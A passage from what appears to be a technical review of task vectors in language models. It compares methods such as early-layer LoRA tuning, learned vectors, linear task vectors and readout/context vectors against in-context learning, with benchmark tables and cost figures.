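Zhmoginov and colleagues also trained a small 12-layer model on C4, a large collection of web text. Freezing the vector after roughly the first 100 tokens of a passage helped at first, but after about 200 more tokens a vector that kept updating gave better predictions. Replacing the frozen vector with a moving average worked better throughout. A fixed vector suits ordinary text less well because the subject of a web page changes, whereas a demonstrated task stays the same until the prompt ends.

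Other recent methods for language models share parts of this idea. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adds a loss for predicting the next hidden state from the current one and the next token, which encourages each state to summarise the text so far. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) trains a separate compressor to turn a prompt's hidden states into one vector, which then replaces a placeholder's state at an earlier layer. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) is the closest in form to TVP-loss. During fine-tuning, it keeps the model's zero-shot output close to its output with a function vector inserted, but it does so to preserve abilities the model already has.

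## Strengthening task vectors in models already trained

TVP-loss has to be part of training, so it is of little use for a model that is already trained, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers have instead tried changing the model or the prompt so that the hidden states encode the task better, or optimising the vector without changing the model.

### Tuning early or late layers

Han and colleagues reasoned that if early layers encode the task and later layers carry it out, fine-tuning the early layers should help more than the common practice of fine-tuning the last layers. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, using the same word and binary tasks as in their work on task decodability (TD).

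They tuned either the first ten layers or the last ten with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and keeps the original weights fixed. Each run used 10,000 training samples and took about four hours on one GPU. The scores below are for prompts with four demonstrations. The second row repeats the earlier result for prompts that name the task.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Word tasks: TD | Word tasks: accuracy | Binary tasks: TD | Binary tasks: accuracy |
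|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |
| Last ten layers tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| First ten layers tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |

Tuning the first ten layers worked best by a wide margin. On the binary tasks, it brought accuracy close to 100% for every operator except XNOR, whose hidden states still overlapped with those of the random "Null" task. This exception fits the idea that poor encoding limits accuracy.

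The other rows show that execution, as well as encoding, limits accuracy. A model given the instruction "Find the first noun in the sentence" probably encoded the right task, yet it still got about two-thirds of the answers wrong, so it must have failed to carry the task out. Tuning the first ten layers gave nearly the same TD as naming the task but twice the accuracy on the word tasks, so it must also have improved execution. The tuned layers may, for example, mark which words are nouns before the middle layers need that information.

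Han and colleagues measure TD at layers 13 and 15, so tuning the last ten layers could not have changed it. The tuning still raised accuracy on the binary tasks by 40 points, to a higher level than naming the operator did. A low TD therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks the information. The last layers can attend to the demonstrations, and they may use weak signals in the hidden state that a nearest-neighbour test doesn't detect.

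The comparison between early and late layers is also slightly uneven, because a change in the last ten layers has much less of the model left to affect than a change in the first layers. Tuning layers 11–20 as a third group would show whether early layers are special or whether tuning helps more when more layers follow. Han and colleagues also did not insert vectors from the tuned models into zero-shot prompts, so the higher TD does not establish that the vectors became more effective there.

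### Training the vector itself

In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang (not the Yang of TVP-loss) treats the vector as something to train. The model's weights stay fixed and the prompts contain no demonstrations. Training adds a vector θ to a hidden state and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

−log p(y | x, θ)

Here x is a query and y is its correct answer. If the answer has several tokens, the loss is averaged over them. For one insertion point in Llama 3.1 8B, θ has 4,096 numbers. The antonym vector was trained on 240 labelled words, and another 160 were used to decide when to stop training.

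Yang compared learned vectors with two kinds of extracted ones on seven tasks: capitals, first letters, antonyms and four classification benchmarks. To insert vectors in several places at once, Yang learned a separate vector for each place. In-context learning with eight demonstrations averaged just under 80%.

| Insertion point in Llama 3.1 8B | Extracted hidden state | Function vector | Learned vector |
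|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 38% | 37% | 83% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2% | 3% | 78% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18% | 32% | 86% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19% | 6% | 82% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18% | 0% | 51% |
| Last token, layer 16, with demonstrations | 56% | 75% | 85% |

The first row somewhat exaggerates the learned vector's advantage, because researchers normally choose the best layer for an extracted vector, and here the layer was fixed at 16. But the learned vector also did better at every other layer. The gap was largest in late layers, where extracted vectors have almost no effect. Late layers can still use a vector trained for them, so this failure is due more to the extracted vectors than to the layers.

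Adding more vectors did not always help. Accuracy fell to 51% when vectors were added at many tokens and layers at once, mainly because of a drop on the three simple word tasks, which Yang attributes to overfitting.

A learned vector can also compete with other small forms of fine-tuning. On the sentiment benchmark SST-2, one vector scored 92.9%. A minimal version of LoRA with twice as many trained parameters scored 91.6%, and prefix tuning, which trains extra attention inputs, scored 85.7%. These results come from only one dataset, and people usually give LoRA many more parameters.

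#### How the learned vector acts

Once θ is in the last token's hidden state, the output of a later attention head at that token gains the extra term

c W_O W_V θ

(ignoring normalisation). Here c is the token's attention weight on itself, and W_V and W_O are the matrices the head uses to transform what it copies. To see how much of the effect passes through these matrices, Yang summed W_O W_V θ over all later heads, scaled the sum to the length of θ and inserted it in place of θ.

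This restored much of the improvement in five of eight models, but not in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 70B. In all eight models, however, disabling the 10% of later heads ranked most important by a gradient-based score hurt accuracy far more than disabling random heads. Many of these heads are in layers just after the insertion layer.

The information a task vector gives the model may be quite simple. In SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Yang tested a vector trained on SNLI on the other six tasks. With this vector, the model scored 46% on RTE, a similar task that also uses the labels "true" and "false", and no more than 1.3% on the rest. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so the vector made the model answer "true" or "false" but may not have transferred any skill.

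An experiment on SST-2 supports the earlier evidence that many task vectors mainly encode a type of output. Yang fitted a linear map from inserted vectors to the changes they cause in the final hidden state, and used it to construct a vector that should make both "positive" and "negative" more likely. At most layers this vector worked about as well as the trained one, although it was not built to favour the correct label. So the model must already be able to judge the review, and the vector only has to make it answer with one of the two labels.

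### Matching the effect of the demonstrations

A learned vector aims at correct answers. Kwon and colleagues aim instead at the answers that the model would give with demonstrations, including its mistakes. Their goal is to minimise d_NTP, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that they also use to judge task vectors. Doing this directly would require gradient descent. They therefore minimise the squared distance between the final hidden states with demonstrations and with the vector, and prove that

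d_NTP ≤ C √( E_x ‖h_ICL − h_TV‖² )

where C is a constant. If the hidden states are close enough, the predictions must be close too.

The method runs 256 unlabelled queries with and without the same 30 demonstrations. It then fits a matrix W that predicts the effect of the demonstrations from the state h without them:

W* = argmin_W Σ_j ‖(h_ICL,j − h_j) − W h_j‖² + λ‖W‖²

The λ term keeps the entries of W small. The method finds W by solving a single system of linear equations, so it needs no gradient descent. At test time the model processes only the query, and the method adds W*h to the last token's final hidden state.

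Suppose hidden states were single numbers and λ were zero. Two queries have states of 1 and 2, and the demonstrations raise them by 0.5 and 1. The fit gives W = 0.5, so a new query with a state of 3 is raised by 1.5. A single fixed vector would add 0.75, the average of the first two increases, to all three states.

Kwon and colleagues store a matrix of about 16.8 million numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, and every query gets its own vector, although they call the result a linear task vector. When they replaced the matrix with one fixed vector, average accuracy on eight classification benchmarks was 55.7%, below the zero-shot score of 63.5%.

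The reason is probably the insertion point. After the last layer, a fixed vector changes the score of each label by the same amount for every query, so it can only bias the model towards some labels. Making the model answer in the right words also doesn't improve the test result, because the test compares only the task's own labels.

The linear method did better than the extracted vectors on average in all five models, but it never matched ICL:

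| Model | Zero-shot | Best earlier method | Linear method | ICL, 30 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4% | 68.3% | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2% | 70.2% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 70.8% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 69.8% | 77.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.7% | 76.0% | 79.6% | 85.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 9.2 points comes from Llama 2 13B alone, and the average gain over the best earlier method is 5.7 points. The earlier methods include I2CL with its default coefficients. When Kwon and colleagues tuned those coefficients on labelled examples, as I2CL's designers intended, I2CL outperformed the linear method on both Llama 2 models.

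An extension of the method can also transfer the effect of demonstrations from one model to another. Qwen2.5 7B scored 73.6% with its own linear map and 80.0% with one transferred from the 72B model, close to its ICL score of 80.6%. Accuracy fell by 13 points on the question-type benchmark TREC, where the larger model was worse at ICL than the smaller one.

The linear method remains weak on longer answers. On GSM8K math problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 22% with zero-shot prompts, 20% with the linear method and 50% with ICL. Fitting and applying the map at every generated token raised the score only to 29%.

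### A readout vector and a context vector

Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, add trained vectors to the input embeddings, which are the tokens' vectors before the first layer. At that point a vector can influence every layer, and there is no best layer to search for. They train two vectors for each task:

- The readout vector r goes to the final prompt token and the words that introduce the answer, such as "Short answer:".
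- The context vector c goes to most of the remaining tokens, such as those of the question and the image.

Each vector is divided by the square root of the number of tokens that receive it:

e_t ← e_t + r/√N_r or e_t ← e_t + c/√N_c

The split is needed because a single vector would have to serve very different tokens. In Idefics2, an 8-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, the answer-producing tokens accounted for 76% of the gradient on a flower recognition task. A vector spread over the whole prompt would have put less than 2% of its update on those tokens, because image tokens are so numerous.

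Training uses correct answers, as in Yang's method, but presents each query both with and without demonstrations. Including demonstrations made little difference on text tasks tested without them, where vectors trained on both kinds of prompt scored 92.1%, compared with 91.5% for vectors trained only on zero-shot prompts.

On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, Idefics2 scored 47.6% on zero-shot prompts and 73.4% with the two vectors. Its best ICL score was 67.6%, with 16 demonstrations. On OK-VQA, whose questions also require outside knowledge, it scored 29.5% zero-shot, 61.0% with the vectors and 57.4% with ICL. The vectors were trained on 1,000 labelled examples. The paper reports results from the training epoch that scored best on the validation questions, which slightly inflates the scores of trained methods relative to ICL.

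The researchers also tested five text models on the 18 tasks from Hendel and colleagues. The two vectors averaged 91.5%, compared with 90.8% for ICL with 15 demonstrations and 75.8% for an extracted hidden state.

Ding and colleagues then applied the two vectors separately in Idefics2. Without either, the first token of the correct answer often ranked above the other possible answers on VQAv2, but the model almost never produced it. Adding only the readout vector made the model answer, while adding only the context vector improved the ranking but rarely changed what the model wrote. They conclude that the vectors mainly bring out answers the model already has, which is also the most natural reading of Yang's result on SST-2.

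### Data and cost compared with few-shot prompting

The methods that beat ICL also used far more labelled data than the prompt contained:

| Method and model | Labelled examples per task | Numbers stored per task | Accuracy | ICL in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector, Llama 3.1 8B | 400 for antonyms | 4,096 | 83.5% | just under 80% (8 demonstrations) |
| Linear method, Llama 3.1 8B | 30, plus 256 unlabelled queries | 16.8 million | 75.5% | 82.7% (30 demonstrations) |
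| Readout and context vectors, GPT-J | up to 320 | 8,192 | 91.9% | 91.0% (15 demonstrations) |

The rows use different tasks, so each accuracy is comparable only with the ICL score beside it. Even that comparison is uneven for the two trained methods. Four hundred antonym pairs would easily fit in a Llama 3.1 prompt, and ICL with all of them might close the gap. Few-shot prompting is still the obvious choice for someone with only eight labelled examples.

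A stored vector has the advantage of speed. In Kwon and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a query took 0.224 seconds with 30 demonstrations and 0.023 seconds with the linear method. Fitting the matrix took 43 seconds, so the method saves time overall only after about 210 queries. Storing the demonstrations' activations between queries would also speed up ICL, but would take more memory.

The savings are larger with images. Idefics2 took 1.43 seconds to produce its first token with eight demonstrations, and 0.098 seconds with the two vectors instead, the same as with a zero-shot prompt. All these methods require access to the model's internal states, which commercial services rarely provide.

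### Whether a trained vector is evidence about in-context learning

Yang argues that learned vectors capture the essence of in-context learning because they move hidden states towards the path those states follow when the prompt contains demonstrations. To support this, Yang measures how often a hidden state decodes to the correct label, how well it separates that label from the wrong one, and how closely it aligns with the label words in general. But all three measures track progress towards a correct answer in the right format, so any intervention that produced such answers would probably give similar results.

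In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors inserted before about layer 18 take several layers to affect these measures, while those inserted after layer 20 affect them immediately. Ordinary ICL states begin to align with the labels at the same depth. This match may only show where the model starts turning hidden states into output words, whether the task came from an inserted vector or from examples in the prompt.

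A learned vector can reasonably be seen as a small fine-tuned parameter instead, because its training uses no demonstrations and it works at tokens and layers where extracted vectors fail. It also often outperforms ICL, whereas a faithful copy of what the model forms from demonstrations should reproduce the model's errors. The linear method is more closely tied to ICL, since it is trained to reproduce ICL's hidden states. But it acts after the last layer, so it describes the total effect of the demonstrations and not how the model produces that effect.

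A learned vector shows what a frozen model can do with one added vector, so it could settle why extracted vectors fail on bijection tasks. If a learned vector succeeded, the problem would be how the model builds its vector from demonstrations. If careful training failed too, one added vector probably can't make the model do the task. Neither Yang nor Ding and colleagues included a bijection task.
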